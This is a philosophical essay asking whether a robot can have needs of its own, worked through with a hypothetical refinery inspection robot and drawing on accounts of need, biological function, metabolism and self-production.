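# Can a Machine Have Needs, and What in a Robot Would Have Them?

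## What a need is, and what a robot is made of

People say that a robot needs charging, much as they say that a cat needs food. A need is a relation between a thing and something it must have to achieve some end. Most philosophical writing on needs is about human beings and what neighbours or governments owe to people who lack food, shelter or medicine. A smaller literature covers what it is to need something and what kinds of thing can have needs, using plants, fires, soil and machinery as test cases.

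The remark about the robot raises two questions. Does the machine itself have this need, as a cat has a need for food, or do only its users need it to be ready? And if the machine itself has the need, what in it has the need: the program, the computer, the body, or the whole robot? Philosophers call the thing that has a need its bearer.

A hypothetical inspection robot makes both questions easier to think about. It drives around a refinery at night and photographs valves and gauges. Its battery holds 400 watt-hours (Wh). The robot draws 80 watts when it drives and 20 watts when it stands still with its sensors, radio and onboard computer on, so a full battery lasts five hours of driving or twenty hours of standing. The program that plans its route runs in a data center hundreds of kilometres away, on a separate power supply, and sends instructions over a radio link.

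### The full form of a need claim

Suppose the display shows 100 Wh left, and the engineer on duty says the robot needs charging. Whether that is true depends on the task. The night's round takes two hours of driving and uses 160 Wh, so the robot needs charging to complete it. It could still drive back to the dock without charging, since that takes half an hour and uses 40 Wh.

Stated in full, then, a need claim has four places: X needs Y for end Z in circumstances C. The claim is true if X cannot reach Z without Y so long as C holds. The philosopher Garrett Thomson put nearly the same thing in a schema that McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, quotes: "X is a necessary condition of A's f-ing in circumstances C". (Thomson's X is the thing required, and his A is the thing that requires it.)

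The word "cannot" is strong. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, interprets claims about needs as claims about what holds in every relevant possibility. "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" is true if Hillary has 2,383 delegates in every possibility in which the election follows its rules and she wins. Likewise, the robot needs charging for its round only if, given the circumstances, it could not possibly complete the round on the charge it has. If the refinery keeps a spare battery that a technician could swap in, the robot does not strictly need charging. It needs energy, which either charging or a battery swap could supply. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, makes this distinction between a need and whatever satisfies it, such as my need for water and the water itself.

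In ordinary speech people drop Z and C, which makes very different claims look alike. "A fire needs oxygen", "a car needs oil" and "a child needs food" all have the same grammar, but they look much less alike once the ends are stated. The fire needs oxygen to keep burning, but it is hard to see how going out is bad for the fire. The child needs food to live and grow, and going without is plainly bad for the child. The car is harder to classify. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, explained that machinery needs oil in that "running without oil is bad for it, or it runs badly without oil". Those are not quite the same claim, because an engine can run badly and disappoint its driver without anything being bad for the engine. Something can be bad for the engine only if the engine has a good of its own, meaning that it can itself fare well or badly, apart from how well it serves its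 users. The dispute about robots is mostly over whether any machine has such a good.

The fact that needs explain events does little to show that a robot has them. *Needs as Causes* (Shaw, 2024) begins from the observation that people come to harm because their needs go unmet. A flat battery explains a stranded robot just as well, but lack of oxygen also explains why a fire went out, without showing that the fire had needs.

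You can't tell from grammar alone what the missing end is. Fletcher gives "Hillary needs water" three readings: she is badly dehydrated, a dystopian government requires every citizen to carry water, or it is time to water Hillary's prize plants. Some philosophers conclude that every need claim is short for a longer one that names an end. Others think that some claims are complete as they stand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, if someone says that Mary needs a hat, it is sensible to ask what for, and the answer (so as not to get sunburnt) is informative, but it would be bizarre to ask the same question about a baby who needs its diaper changed. David Wiggins, who wrote one of the standard papers on need, held that in such cases the purpose, which is to avoid harm, is already part of what "need" means.

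When judging claims about what machines need, it is safer to always state what the need is for. As McLeod points out, it may well be that whatever a thing needs, it needs for some end, Z, but Z can be an outcome that nobody aims at.

In English, one rough test of whose need is in question is whether the subject can be said to "have a need". "The noise needs to be kept below 80 dB" is a normal sentence, while "the noise has a need to be kept below 80 dB" is not. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of ‘Need’*, traces the difference to syntax. The normal sentence means that it needs to be that the noise stays below 80 dB, just as "Tom seems to be sleeping" means that it seems that Tom is sleeping, so it does not ascribe a need to the noise. "Has a need" is more like "wants" and does ascribe something to its subject. So an evil king who orders an execution can truly declare that Tom needs to be executed,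 but not that Tom has a need to be executed.

"The robot needs charging" may therefore mean only that it needs to be the case that someone charges the robot. "The robot has a need for charging" is a stronger claim, and it sounds odder to most people. The oddness doesn't prove much, since Shaw allows that usage is at least neutral on whether inanimate things can have needs. Shaw's explanation of the oddness is more useful. To say that a thing has a need, we must be able to make sense of some possibilities being better than others for that thing. We can do this for a plant but not for the planet Jupiter. The test doesn't settle which of the two a given robot resembles.

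### Needs, wants and goals

A want is a state of mind directed at getting something, whether or not one needs it. A person can also need something without wanting it. McLeod's example is a hunger striker who knows he needs food but doesn't want it. His protest would make no sense if he thought that refusing food also removed his need for it. Shaw describes a man who dislikes the look of his nose and wants plastic surgery, though it sounds false to say that he needs it.

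English speakers are not strict about this. Shaw also notes that the surgery begins to sound like a need once the man has been obsessed with his nose for years, and that a doctor may say an addict in withdrawal "has a need" for heroin. In these cases, people treat a strong enough craving as a need. Under the four-place form, a craving alone does not establish a need. The addict needs heroin for some end, perhaps immediate relief, if he cannot reach that end without it, and he may also need to stay off heroin to live.

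Plants have needs but, as far as anyone can tell, no wants. Anscombe argued that to say a plant needs a certain environment is to say that it will not flourish without it, and this is true or false whatever the gardener wants. So a lack of wants would not show that the robot has no needs. If its program sends it to the dock whenever its charge falls below 80 Wh, that is at most something like a want for charge, and not yet evidence of a need.

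Needs also differ from goals. A goal is an outcome that someone or something pursues, whereas the end in a need claim can be any outcome that the bearer reaches or misses. Newborn infants need nourishment, as Fletcher observes, but they do not have aims. Something can also be useful for a goal without being needed. If the planning program's goal is to finish the round early, a clear service road helps, but the robot does not need one as long as it can reach the valves in time by another route.

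An instrumental need exists only because someone or something has a certain goal or purpose. An absolute need, such as an organism's need for water, does not depend on anyone's goals. Philosophers disagree about whether absolute needs exist, but nobody doubts that instrumental ones do. The robot's need for charge to complete its round looks like a clear example of an instrumental need, because the refinery's operators want the valves checked.

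A standing need is also different from a pressing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these dispositional and occurrent needs, and uses sleep as the example. Human beings need sleep in general, but someone who has just woken from a good night's rest does not need it now. Similarly, a robot that has just left its dock needs charge in general but not now. The low battery gives the engineer a reason to say that the robot needs charging, but the question about machines is whether the standing need is the robot's own.

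### The parts of a robot

"The robot" is not a precise name for a bearer. At least five things might be meant by it.

- The stored program is a set of instructions on a disk. It can exist in many identical copies, and it stays on the disk whether the power is on or off.
- The running process is a program while a computer executes it. The planner's process holds a map, the robot's last known position and the next valve on the list, and it ends when someone stops it or its computer loses power.
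- The computer is the physical machine that executes the program, with its chips and memory.
- The body is the frame, wheels, motors, cameras and battery.
- The whole robot, or embodied agent, is the whole that senses and acts in the world through the body, including whatever controls that body.

In a robot vacuum cleaner that does its own planning, all of these sit inside one plastic case, and there is seldom any reason to distinguish them. In the inspection robot, they are in different places. A small onboard computer steers the wheels, and the robot also depends on a much larger computer in a distant data center. When the battery runs out, the wheels stop and the onboard process ends, but the stored programs are untouched and the planner keeps running in the data center, waiting for a reply. So if charging meets a need, apparently only some of these things could have that need.

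It is also unclear where the whole robot ends. If the embodied agent includes whatever controls the body, then the machine in the corridor is only part of the robot. The planner is another part, and it runs in a data center among computers that do work for other customers. The operators there may move it from one computer to another during the night.

### Two senses of "non-organic"

One quick way to deny that robots have needs is to point out that they are not organic. "Organic" has two senses, and the denial requires a different defence in each.

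"Non-organic" may describe what a system is made of or how it is organized. Animals and plants are made largely of water and carbon compounds, while the inspection robot is mostly steel, copper and silicon. As for organization, an organism exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings and uses them to keep rebuilding itself, which biologists call metabolism. Its parts depend on one another for upkeep, whereas a technician has to replace a robot's worn wheels.

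Something can be organic in one sense and not in the other. An oak table is made of organic material but has none of the organization of a living oak. A machine of metal and silicon that made and replaced its own parts would be non-organic in its material, but much less clearly so in its organization. Anyone who rests the case on material has to explain why carbon should matter to having needs. Organization is a more promising basis, but those who argue from it have to name the features that count and accept that a machine with those features would qualify. The inspection robot is non-organic in both senses, so we cannot use it to determine which of them matters.

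### The main answers, and the order of judgment

The most deflationary view is that robots have only instrumental needs, which come from the goals of their makers and users. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of biology, claimed that only living things have needs, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden denied that computers have them. Another view is that a machine would have needs if it were precarious, meaning that it would fall apart unless it kept acting to maintain itself. On a more generous view, a machine needs only homeostasis to qualify, which means keeping internal conditions such as temperature or charge within limits, as some robots already do. These views also differ on what in a robot would have the needs, since a body can wear out in ways that a stored program cannot.

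Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions under the same words. To judge a particular claim, it helps to take the questions in this order:

1. State the claim in full: what needs what, for which end, in which circumstances.
2. Find whose end the need serves, the machine's own or that of the people who use it.
3. Decide whether only living things can have needs. If so, and the machine is not alive, it has none of its own.
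4. Test what the machine stands to lose by going without. Stopping until someone recharges it is one thing, and coming apart for good is another.
5. Identify the bearer. Where the program runs far from the body, or has no body at all, ask this of the process and its computer separately.
6. Keep the need apart from feeling and from moral claims. That a robot needs charge does not show that it minds going without, or that anyone ought to plug it in.

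## Deciding whose end the need serves

Anscombe, in the same paper where she remarks that machinery needs oil, claims that a plant needs a certain environment whatever the gardener wants. In the passage, which McLeod quotes, she adds that the gardener's wants determine only whether this fact influences what he does. If he wants the ivy dead, he will stop watering it, but the ivy still needs water.

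The same holds for engines. A generator still needs oil to run even if a neighbour wants it to seize up. So we can't distinguish the plant from the machine by asking whether each still needs something when nobody nearby cares.

It is more useful to ask where the standard comes from. An engine runs badly when it falls short of what people built it to do. If a sculptor buys the engine to weld it into a fountain and wants it to rust, it doesn't need oil for that purpose. If a florist buys a rose to dry it, the florist's purpose doesn't require water either, but going without water still seems bad for the rose. This suggests a rough test. If the end changes when the user's purpose changes and the thing itself stays the same, the end belonged to the user.

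Suppose the refinery retires the inspection robot and gives it to the fire brigade, which wants a heavy obstacle for a smoke-filled training room. The robot needed charging to complete its round, but now it has no round, and the brigade would rather it didn't move. The robot still can't drive without charge, but this only states a condition for an outcome, just as a boulder on level ground can't roll without a push. Charging is a need of the robot's own only if there is some reason to count driving, rather than sitting still, as the robot's end.

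### Needs that depend on goals and needs that do not

Instrumentalists hold that every need depends on some end, goal or purpose. Absolutists hold that some needs do not. In his 2015 paper, McLeod counts Brian Barry, Antony Flew and Harry Frankfurt among the instrumentalists, and Anscombe, Wiggins and Thomson among the absolutists. He also separates four claims that instrumentalists tend to make together:

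- Whatever a thing needs, it needs for something.
- A need claim that leaves out the "for what" is short for one that includes it.
- What fills the gap is always an end, goal or purpose.
- The need exists only because of that end, goal or purpose, which may belong to the needy thing itself or to someone else.

Absolutists can accept that every need is for something, so the real disagreement is over whether needs exist only because of goals.

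Flew bases his case for instrumentalism on the observation that it is always appropriate to ask "What for?" when people say they need something. McLeod replies that people need oxygen to breathe, whether or not they want to breathe. Someone who wants to breathe must have oxygen because of how bodies work, not because of what he wants.

This reply does little to help the robot's case, even though its motors also require current whatever anyone wants. McLeod points out that some necessities are not needs in the relevant sense. An organism necessarily has physical parts, but it can't exist even briefly without them, whereas the needs that matter in ethics can go unmet for a while. A robot can certainly lack charge for a while, but we can infer only what driving requires from the fact that its motors draw current. We still have no reason to think that driving is the robot's end.

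Wiggins and Thomson argue from the meaning of the word "need". In Wiggins's example, a man says that he needs £200 to buy a suit. We reply that he doesn't need £200, because he doesn't need to buy the suit. If he answered by naming an occasion when he wanted to wear it, he would be deliberately misunderstanding us. To show that he needs the money in the stronger sense, he has to show that his life will be blighted without the suit, or something similar. Wiggins concludes that "need" has both an instrumental sense, in which almost any purpose will do, and an absolute sense, which has avoiding harm built into it.

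Thomson restricts which outcomes count in his schema. For an instrumental need, the outcome must be one of the bearer's aims. For what he calls a fundamental need, it must be that the bearer does not suffer serious harm.

Both conditions are hard for a robot to meet. It has a fundamental need for charge only if running flat would seriously harm it, and whether anything can harm a robot is what we were trying to find out. It may not have an instrumental need by Thomson's definition either, because the night's round is the refinery's aim, not the robot's. McLeod argues that a thing with no ends of its own can still have "proxy" instrumental needs, which are needs relative to another being's ends. When people say that a robot needs charge, an update or new tyres, they are probably reporting proxy needs, and what they say is often true.

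In *To Have a Need*, Colton thinks it is roughly right to say that needing something means requiring it to avoid harm, but that philosophers have not clarified the relevant notion of harm. Colton also extends the definition to what we require to reduce danger. A climber needs a rope even if she would probably have reached the top without falling. Similarly, an engineer might say that the robot needs a reserve of charge on a night when it would most likely finish without one. But danger is danger of harm to something, so we still can't tell from the wider definition whether the robot or the refinery is at risk.

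McLeod's own defence of absolute needs does not require "need" to have two senses. He argues that organisms could have needed nutrition even if none had ever been conscious. Every organism has biological needs, but not every organism has desires, so an instrumentalist must trace a wild plant's need for water to somebody else's goals. If nobody cares about the plant, there are no such goals. The argument also applies to newborn infants, who need food before they have any goals.

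Two of McLeod's examples matter for machines because they separate what causes a need from what the need depends on. Tom, a newborn, exists because of his parents, but they are not the reason human babies have needs. In the other example, someone swallows a poisonous pill as part of an experiment because he wants to end up needing the antidote. His wish brought the need about, but once he has taken the pill, he needs the antidote no matter what he wants. So even if a machine has its needs because of somebody's wishes, those needs may still be its own.

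McLeod also asks what instrumentalists mean by a goal. If only beings with minds can have goals, then plants have no needs of their own, which is implausible. If goals include the functions of organs, then instrumentalists must say that a plant needs water because its roots have the function of taking it up. This is backwards, since we explain the roots' function by the plant's need for water.

A robot's needs, by contrast, seem to depend on what people want it to do. The refinery wanted photographs of its valves, the engineers chose wheels and a battery to get them, and the need for charge followed from those choices. Before anyone had decided what the robot was for, nobody could have said what it would need. McLeod concludes that there is no real distinction between being an organism and having biological needs. It is hard to say anything similar of the robot and its need for charge, because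 it could sit discharged in a warehouse for a year and still be the same robot.

McLeod's arguments therefore don't show that robots have any absolute needs, but they don't rule it out either. He allows that some absolute needs, such as certain psychological ones, may not be biological. He uses biological needs as examples because they are vivid, and because one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that all needs are instrumental.

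McLeod also distinguishes needs by whether meeting them secures survival, the avoidance of harm, or flourishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists doubts about whether needs are objective among the reasons for scepticism about them. McLeod answers that, at least for survival, we can find out by observation what an organism must have to stay alive, without making a value judgment. Anscombe's engine doesn't need oil to survive, since it continues to exist without it. At most, it needs oil to avoid harm, and claims about harm depend on a standard of normal functioning. For an engine, that standard apparently comes from the people who built it.

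Instrumentalists say that how much a need matters depends on what it is for, but they have been vague about how this works. Stabell's *Instrumental Needs* (2024) addresses this with a relational account, which combines principles about how reasons carry over from one thing to another with work on how strong reasons are, so that we can assess how much significance a particular need receives from its end. At the refinery, charging would be very important if the robot needed it for a round that checks for gas leaks, but not if a second robot had already completed the round.

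Stabell thinks the account can explain even "basic needs", which some philosophers believe require a non-instrumental explanation. But it is of limited use for machines, because it helps us assess how much a need matters once we know the end but doesn't show that the robot has an end.

The paper also suggests that absolutists could use the same analysis to relate intermediate needs to absolute ones. This helps because the needs of machines often come in chains. The robot needs someone to clean the contacts on its dock so that it can charge, so that it can complete its round, so that the refinery can find leaks before they hurt anyone. If you follow the chain to its last step, you can see whose end it serves. This one stops with the people who work at the refinery. If the robot had an absolute need for charge, a second chain would stop at the robot.

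### The argument from function

Driving may count as the robot's own end for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone wanting it to drive. One proposal appeals to function, an approach philosophers developed to explain how plants can have interests. Basl (2012), in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, describes as a central dogma of environmental ethics the view that organisms, but not artifacts, have goods of their own that are due moral consideration. Teleology is directedness at an end. An aetiological account explains it by history, so a part is for whichever of its effects explains why it is there.

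For a sugar maple, the argument goes like this:

1. Maples have broad leaves because, among their ancestors, trees with such leaves captured more light and left more offspring.
2. So the leaves are there because of what they do, which gives them a purpose.
3. A tree whose parts have purposes is directed at ends, such as growing and reproducing, even though nobody intended this.
4. What helps the tree reach those ends is good for it, and what gets in the way is bad for it. Sunlight is good for the maple and acid rain is bad for it, even if no one knows that the tree exists.

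Something can be in a thing's interest even if the thing doesn't care about it, as sunlight is for a maple.

History matters here because accounts of function that leave it out don't give us ends. Defining the heart's function as whatever it contributes to the body describes its role accurately, but a thing can have a role without having an end. A pebble can divert the water in a stream without being there in order to divert it.

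The same steps also work for artifacts, which is a difficulty. A wheelbarrow has two handles because somebody chose them for lifting. The robot's battery is its size because the engineers wanted it to outlast a round, and its wheels are there because they carry the cameras to the valves. So the robot is directed at an end, charge is good for it, and a flat battery is bad for it. By the same reasoning, exploding is presumably good for a bomb, and a thermos and an alarm clock each have a good of their own too.

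Anyone who denies that artifacts have goods of their own has to deny either that history gives parts real purposes or that having parts with purposes is enough for having a good. Accepting that artifacts have goods doesn't imply that anyone ought to care about the good of a thermos.

Critics of the historical account have looked for cases in which it implies a purpose where there is none. In one, from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a scientist notices a break in a hose that carries chlorine gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The break is still there because it releases gas, so the account seems to imply that releasing gas is its function. Defenders can reply that this effect explains why the break persists but not why the hose broke, whereas the benefits of broad leaves do explain why present-day maples have them.

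Accidental duplicates are harder to deal with. If a heap of chemicals by chance formed an exact copy of a garden rose, the copy would take up water, make nectar and attract bees. But its parts would have no history of selection, so on this account they would have no purposes, and drought would not be bad for it. It's difficult to believe that drought could be bad for only one of two identical roses in the same dry bed. The same problem would arise for two identical robots if engineers had designed one and an accident in a scrapyard had produced the other.

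Synthetic organisms, which researchers design and build in a laboratory, raise a version of this problem outside thought experiments. A synthetic bacterium could be exactly like a wild one but have a different history, so the account implies that different things might be good for each. The philosopher Sune Holm addressed this challenge in his 2012 paper *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*. Basl replied the same year, and the title of his reply makes his view plain.

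A maple has no desires, so if the history of its parts doesn't explain why acid rain is bad for it, something else must. This is a good reason not to abandon history lightly, but it is weaker if another explanation is available. One possibility is self-production, the way an organism makes and replaces its own parts. On that account, the accidental rose would need water from its first moment, and the wheelbarrow would have no needs.

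### Are a machine's purposes borrowed?

Many people will want to say that the wheelbarrow's purposes are its maker's. On this view, a maple has ends of its own, while an artifact gets its ends only from the people who designed it or use it.

We can't explain an artifact's purposes without mentioning its maker's intentions, but we often have to look outside a thing to explain its own ends. Poison ivy may have its toxin because of the animals that fed on its ancestors, and the toxin still protects the ivy. Intentions don't obviously change this. Suppose parents choose their daughter's genes and upbringing so that she will want to be a musician, and she grows up wanting it badly and practises every day. The goal is hers, even though explaining it involves her parents' plans.

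Alternatively, the claim might be that people make artifacts in order to use them, but people have bred animals for use too. Shepherds bred dogs to herd sheep, and a broken leg is bad for the dog as well as inconvenient for the shepherd. A dog's injury might be bad for it only because it feels pain, so a plant is a better test. Growers have bred blueberry bushes for more and tastier fruit. Alkaline soil slows a bush's growth and makes it more vulnerable to disease, which seems bad for the bush apart from the lost crop. Biologists have also engineered microbes to produce an ingredient of a malaria drug. If the company that owns them goes bankrupt, the microbes still need nutrients to live, even though nobody needs the ingredient from them any more.

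These cases show that a thing made for use can have a good of its own, but not that being made for use gives it one. In each case, the thing has ends besides its owner's. Without the grower, the blueberry bush still has its own growth as an end. The two sets of ends can even conflict, as when growers breed seedless grapes, which suits people who eat grapes but doesn't help the vine reproduce. This is a problem for the historical account. Growers selected seedlessness for its effects, just as natural selection kept the vine's leaves for theirs, so if selection is all that matters, seedlessness serves one of the vine's own ends.

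When we remove the refinery's ends from the robot, it's much less clear what is left. Somebody chose its battery so that it could photograph valves, but that is the refinery's end. Defenders of the argument from function will answer that we are treating the robot differently only because it isn't alive, and that we need to say why life should matter. This demand is fair, because someone who thinks that the vine has an end of its own and the robot doesn't must be able to point to a relevant difference between them.

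If human beings died out, would rusting be bad for the cast-iron pans they left soaking in the sink? Some people would naturally say yes, just as they say that water is bad for electronics. But the example is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to think of a pan without thinking of cooking. If we describe the pan as a disc of iron slowly becoming iron oxide, the sense that something bad is happening to it mostly disappears. Describing a dying maple in chemical terms might have a similar effect, so the exercise doesn't prove that the pan has no good, but it does show how easily we imagine a user even when none exists.

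### Goals acquired in training

Unlike the wheelbarrow, whose maker chose every part, a machine that learns has some features its engineers did not choose. In training, a computer runs a program on many practice tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the program's numerical settings so that later attempts score higher. Moosavi (2023), in *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?*, observes that learning gives such machines an important sense of independence, since they can act in ways that we do not directly determine. Their purposes might therefore seem less borrowed from their makers.

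Suppose the refinery's engineers train the route planner in a simulation and give it a point for every readable photograph of a valve, but don't program any rule about the dock. Early versions of the planner drive the simulated robot until its battery is flat and miss half the valves. After many thousands of attempts, the planner sends the robot back to charge whenever it has less than 80 Wh left. This habit exists because of its effects, as the maple's leaves do. According to the historical account, the habit therefore has a purpose, even though no engineer had that rule in mind.

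But the engineers did choose the score, and training produced the charging habit only because a charged robot takes more photographs. Suppose they had also awarded a large bonus for ending each night with exactly zero charge, perhaps to collect data on how batteries age. Training could then have produced a planner that runs the robot flat every night. By the same reasoning, an empty battery would be good for the robot. It seems more plausible that a full battery and an empty one are each good for getting a high score, but not for the robot.

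The problem also arises for living things. A honeybee's barbed sting usually kills the worker that uses it on a mammal, and natural selection kept the sting because it protects the colony. So the sting has a purpose, but using it is hardly good for that bee. A defender of the function argument could insist that it is, since stinging achieves what the sting is for. But then "good for the bee" no longer means that the bee fares well, which is what we wanted to know about the maple and the robot. The argument's weak point is its last step, which infers that something has a good of its own because it is directed at ends.

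Training also makes it less certain what a machine's goal is. If a green lamp hung above the dock in every simulated refinery, the planner may have learned to send the robot toward green lamps when its charge is low. If the green lamp in the real refinery hangs above an emergency shower, such a robot will park under the shower and run out of charge. Judged by its history, the habit was meant to get the robot charged and has failed, even though the robot reached what the planner now steers toward. Anyone who says that a trained machine has a need because of "its own goal" has to say which of these goals they mean and explain why missing it would be bad for the machine, rather than just a failure to reach the goal.

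### Errors to watch for

An owner's loss is different from a loss to the machine. When a laptop falls down the stairs, its owner loses money and perhaps a week's work, and "that was bad for the laptop" can seem to describe the same loss. We can separate the two by imagining that the owner has insurance and a backup, and wanted a new laptop anyway. If the fall was still bad for something, it was bad for the laptop, and anyone who thinks so should be able to explain how. Similarly, when a robot runs out of charge halfway around the refinery, the valves it misses are a problem for the operators, who would have the same problem if a technician had overslept.

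An argument can also, partway through, drop the end that a need serves. It may start with "the robot needs charging to finish its round", shorten that to "the robot needs charging", and conclude that there is something the robot needs, as if it were a hungry animal. Restoring "to finish its round" usually shows whose purpose the round serves.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a machine's needs because somebody made it. That reasoning would also rule out needs in a sheepdog or a synthetic bacterium, and it is close to saying that Tom can't need milk because his parents planned to have him. If the robot has no needs of its own, that must be because of what the robot is like now.

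Always returning to its dock does not show that a robot is looking after itself, because the robot that learned to run flat every night would pursue an empty battery just as reliably.

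## Deciding whether only living things can have needs

Even if the history of a machine's parts doesn't give it an end of its own, the way it stays in existence might. Hans Jonas thought organisms and machines differ most in how they stay in existence. In 1953 he published an essay against the wider claims of cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback. Some of its founders held that a machine has a purpose in the same sense as an animal does if it corrects its course toward a target. Jonas replied that animals act because they need things, and that feedback doesn't explain need.

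In steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. An organism exists only by renewing itself through metabolism, and when this exchange with its surroundings ends, so does the organism.
2. An organism also strives to go on existing.
3. Need comes from these two facts together. The organism requires things from outside, and it requires them for an end of its own, which is to continue.
4. A machine exists whether it is running or at rest, so it doesn't have to run in order to exist.
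5. So only living things have needs.

"Strives" is the hardest word in the argument to interpret. If it means wanting to live, an oak doesn't strive, and the argument implies that oaks have no needs. If it only means acting in ways that tend to keep one going, an oak strives, but perhaps so does a robot that drives to its charging dock. Jonas meant something between the two. He thought we recognize striving in other organisms because we are living bodies ourselves and know from our own experience what it is to depend on air and food.

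*Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) lists among Hans Jonas's core ideas that evolution makes it implausible that only humans act for purposes, and that metabolism helps identify the beings that do. We share ancestors with oaks, which is some reason to think they are like us in this respect, but this tells us little about machines, which share no ancestors with any living thing. If we can't recognize striving in a machine, that may only be because we are made of different material. The claims about renewal and rest are easier to test.

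### A robot that perishes when it stops

Suppose the refinery is in the far north and the inspection robot works outdoors. Its battery cells contain a water-based liquid, and a 20-watt heater keeps the liquid from freezing, so a full battery lets the robot stand for ten hours instead of twenty. If the charge runs out, the heater turns off, the liquid freezes and cracks the cells, and they can't be recharged.

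A technician could replace the cells, and most people would call the result the same robot. In a stronger version of the example, the maker also runs the liquid through the motors and the onboard computer, where ice does the same damage. If this robot stops for a night, only scrap is left in the morning, so the premise that a machine exists whether it is running or at rest is false here.

The freezing robot is also precarious, since it has to keep fetching charge for its heater. But it doesn't rebuild any of its parts. Its bearings wear out just as the ordinary robot's do, and a technician replaces them. Jonas's organisms perish if they stop rebuilding themselves, while this robot perishes if it stops fetching charge. Does it need charge in the way that a cat needs food?

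If a robot had needs of its own just because stopping would destroy it, its maker could give it needs by buying cheaper cells and take them away by buying cells that tolerate the cold. That is hard to believe. In McLeod's example of the poisonous pill, a man gives himself a need by making himself vulnerable, but he already had a life to lose. It isn't clear that the robot had anything comparable to lose before the maker chose its cells.

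An ice sculpture in a restaurant freezer melts if the power fails. A freezer with a backup generator that starts automatically even acts to prevent this. Yet the restaurant needs the power, and few people would say that the sculpture does.

Conversely, some things can rebuild themselves but don't perish when they stop. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, considers seeds and spores that have lain frozen for centuries. Some slight activity may continue in them, but she argues that even if biochemists found it had stopped completely, we wouldn't call a spore dead as long as it could metabolize again in suitable conditions. We already have the phrase "suspended animation" for this.

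| | Perishes if it stops | Rebuilds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspection robot | No | No |
| Freezing robot | Yes | No |
| Spore with no activity at all | No | Yes, once it thaws |
| Cat | Yes | Yes |

People readily say that the spore needs water once it thaws, and it seems natural to say that it has a standing need for water even while frozen. Jonas's contrast between running and resting therefore doesn't separate things with needs from things without them, since some machines perish at rest and some organisms survive it. If our reactions to these cases are right, whether a thing rebuilds itself matters more than whether it perishes when it stops.

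These reactions aren't proof, because we ascribe needs to anything alive by habit and may be doing so here. To rely on these reactions, we need to explain what rebuilding is and why it would give a thing a purpose.

### What counts as metabolism

Jonas's argument depends on the idea of metabolism. Boden distinguished three senses of the word to decide whether there could be life inside a computer, a possibility that researchers in artificial life (A-Life) call "strong A-Life". Her paper is about life rather than need, so its conclusions settle whether machines have needs only if Jonas was right to connect the two.

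In the weakest sense, to metabolize is to depend on energy to exist as a single material thing. Virtual creatures metabolize in this sense, because they stop existing if someone unplugs the computers they run on. Boden's example is Tierra, a virtual world by the botanist Tom Ray, in which strings of computer code copy themselves and compete for memory. Some strings evolved that had lost their own copying instructions and used those of other strings.

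The route planner in the data center qualifies for the same reason. This sense is very broad, though. Boden says that volcanoes don't metabolize, but an active volcano also depends on energy to exist, so dependence alone doesn't seem to exclude it.

A stronger sense requires each individual to have its own store of energy, which it uses to act. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, that moved around the floor and stopped every so often to recharge. They qualify, as does the inspection robot with its 400 Wh. A simulated rat does not qualify, even if its energy level falls when it fights and rises when it eats, because that level is a number in memory and the electricity that runs the simulation comes from a wall socket.

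This sense of "metabolism" presupposes a body, so it doesn't capture what biologists mean by the word. It also doesn't seem to be enough for needs, because a torch stores its own energy and uses it to shine, yet seems to have no needs.

In the strongest sense, metabolism includes using matter and energy to build and maintain the body itself. Boden derives several requirements from this:

- New matter for the body can't come from nothing, so the organism has to make new molecules, which then become part of it.
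- Every physical thing tends toward disorder, so the organism has to keep exchanging energy with its surroundings.
- An organism that relied on whatever energy was at hand would be vulnerable to the first shortage, so organisms that can store energy have a great advantage.
- Storing energy and releasing it again takes further chemical steps, which produce waste, and other processes have to neutralize or expel the waste.

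Tierra's creatures and Walter's robots fail these requirements. The "norns" of *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game with a crude model of metabolism, fail them too. Each norn had a virtual body chemistry drawn from 255 substances, with feedback loops for glucose, toxins and antibodies, and some players mourned when one died. But the glucose was only a number in the program, and so was the food that a starving norn lacked.

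Boden's versions of the paper differ slightly on robots. The longer version excludes A-Life robots "as currently envisaged" but adds that a future robot might be a self-regulating material system based on some exotic biochemistry. The abstract of the published version, *Is metabolism necessary?* (1999), says that the strongest sense of metabolism excludes "living non-biochemical robots" altogether. *Alien life* (Boden 2003) describes metabolism as "biochemical fine-tuning". So on her view a robot could be alive, but only if it ran on some kind of biochemistry.

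### Self-production and closure

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had described something close to Boden's strongest sense, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. A self-producing system is a network of processes that makes its own components. These components keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a distinct unit.

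Their basic case is the single cell. Milan Zeleny, a systems theorist, built a computer model of one in 1977, which Boden describes in detail. It has about twenty rules. A catalyst turns two units of raw material into a link, links bond into chains, and a chain can close into a membrane. Raw material can pass through the membrane, but catalysts and loose links can't get out. Links sometimes disintegrate, and loose ones inside then fill the gap. As a diagram:

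> the membrane keeps the catalyst inside → the catalyst turns raw material into links → the links mend the membrane → the membrane keeps the catalyst inside

The inspection robot has a loop too:

> the battery turns the wheels → the wheels carry the robot to the dock → the dock fills the battery → the battery turns the wheels

The robot's loop renews only its charge. When the battery, wheels or dock wear out, a technician outside the loop replaces them. The cell's loop renews the cell's own parts. *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* divides self-maintenance into an interactive side, which secures a flow of energy and matter from the environment, and a constructive side, which produces the system's components. The robot does some of the interactive work but none of the constructive work.

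Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who work on the philosophy of biology, developed a related idea in their 2015 book *Biological Autonomy*. They start from structures that channel a process without being used up by it. Blood vessels, for example, guide blood and stay much the same as it flows. Over months, though, the vessels deteriorate, and the body has to renew them through other processes, which have their own structures to channel them.

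A set of structures has organizational closure when each one depends on another in the set for its upkeep and also helps to maintain another. Matter and energy still have to flow through such a system, which is why an organism can have organizational closure and still need food.

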